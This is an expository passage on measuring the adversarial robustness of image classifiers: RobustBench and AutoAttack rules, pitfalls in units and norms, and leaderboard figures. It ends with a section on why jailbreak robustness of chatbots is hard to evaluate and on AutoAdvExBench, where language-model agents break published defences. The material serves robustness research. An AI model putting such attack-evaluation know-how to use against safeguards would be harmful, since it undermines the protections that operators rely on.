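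RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers started it because there were more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness and it was unclear which methods really worked. To keep out defences that disable the attack without making the model more robust, RobustBench accepts only models that give the same answer every time, have gradients that are generally not zero, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the designs that made tests unreliable in 2018. They also exclude any robust method that needs randomness, so the leaderboard is limited to models that AutoAttack can measure reliably.

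The maintainers add results from stronger attacks when someone finds them. Each entry therefore has two scores, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest known attack.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Even if every attack were perfect, two robustness figures could differ because they summarise the test differently. Carlini and colleagues describe two common summaries. One is the network's worst-case performance at a fixed ε, and the other is the average size of the smallest perturbation that works on each image. These can rank networks differently. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools network A has size 0.3 on every image, while for network B it is 0.1 on half the images and 1 on the other half. The average is higher for B, at 0.55. At ε = 0.2, A is right on every image and B on half of them. At ε = 0.5, A is right on none and B still on half. A full curve of accuracy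 against ε would show these differences, but many papers report a single point.

The choice of norm matters just as much. Croce and Hein list two CIFAR-10 networks from one research group, one with a robust accuracy of 69.2% against Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5 and the other with 49.3% against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the second network's attacker can make much longer perturbations. We therefore can't tell from these figures which network is more robust.

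Mistakes in units can make a test weaker than it appears. Researchers usually give ε for pixel values between 0 and 1, but many programs first divide each pixel value by its standard deviation over the training set, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If someone applies ε = 0.031 after that step, the real limit is about 2 brightness levels out of 255 instead of 8. Published limits can also be inconsistent. For one ImageNet defence, Athalye and colleagues give the limit as a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per pixel value in their table but 0.05 in their text. They also give it as 0.01 in the defence paper's own units, which are relative to the Euclidean length of the image. If a typical pixel value is around 0.5, the correct figure is 0.005, which is a Euclidean length of about 2.6 on their 299-by-299 images.

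Tests can also overstate robustness when a paper reports only the score under its best single attack. Suppose two attacks each break 30 of 100 images that the network labels correctly. The robust accuracy is at most 70% if they break the same 30 images and at most 40% if the two sets don't overlap, but the paper would report 70% in both cases. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image, so that an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it.

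Some papers also limit the number of attack steps as though this were part of the threat model, but a real attacker can usually wait for more steps to run. Athalye and colleagues object that a network isn't more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

These scores also have sampling error, as certified accuracy does. The margin is almost 3 points either way for a score of 28% on AutoAttack's 1,000 ImageNet images, and about 0.9 points for a score near 74% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Differences between two networks tested on the same images are more reliable than the individual scores, but neighbouring entries on a leaderboard can still be too close to rank with confidence.

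### How robust are the best image classifiers?

The table shows the leading RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, as of April 2026. The perturbation limit is 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
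| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. An attack that uses a smooth approximation of the operation removes the whole gain and leaves both networks slightly less robust than the originals. Anyone ranking models by AutoAttack alone would have recorded a new best result on both datasets. The overestimate is small compared with those of 2018, but it is larger than the apparent improvement.

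Robust accuracy has improved, but slowly. Under AutoAttack, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.0% on CIFAR-10, and the best network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 scores 59.5%. The current figure of 73.7% comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues. They measured how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and they consider it impractical to get much beyond 74% by scaling alone. Over the next two years or so, no entry on the leaderboard beat their network when evaluated against the best known attacks. This fits their prediction but is weak evidence for it, since few groups may have had the computing power or the inclination to try.

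Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the images no longer looked like their original class. If the estimate is right, 100% accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255, because a network could reach it only by keeping the original label on images that people would relabel. The study was small, so the exact level is uncertain.

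*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a related objection to the standard ε, arguing that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong because people and simple detection programs can spot them. Visibility to people is a fair criticism of the threat model, but detection by programs is a weaker one, because an attacker who knows about a detector can design around it. Tramèr and colleagues tested a detector that was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks, and it caught none of theirs.

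Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary networks on unperturbed inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the robust models with ordinary networks, which RobustBench leaves out, and finds that the accuracy gap has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

Certified figures are not directly comparable with any of these. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reported earlier, 81.7%, is for perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.14. That is less than a tenth of the length a perturbation can reach when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255.

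### Language models

Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made robustness even harder to test. The threat model is less clear because an attacker can usually send a chatbot any text, and there is no natural ε. Searching for attacks is harder because text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't move a small distance along a gradient. Results are also harder to reproduce when companies change or withdraw their models.

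Attack success is also harder to define for chatbots than for image classifiers. With an image classifier, anyone can check that a perturbation is within the limit and changes the label, so the measured robust accuracy is a valid upper bound on the true value. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers often use another language model to decide. If that model sometimes counts a harmless answer as a successful attack, the measured robustness can be too low as well as too high, so it is no longer a bound in either direction.

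Language models may eventually help test defences. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues (2025), measures how well they break published defences for image classifiers without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the research defences. Models have become much better at programming since these early 2025 results, so current ones would probably do better.
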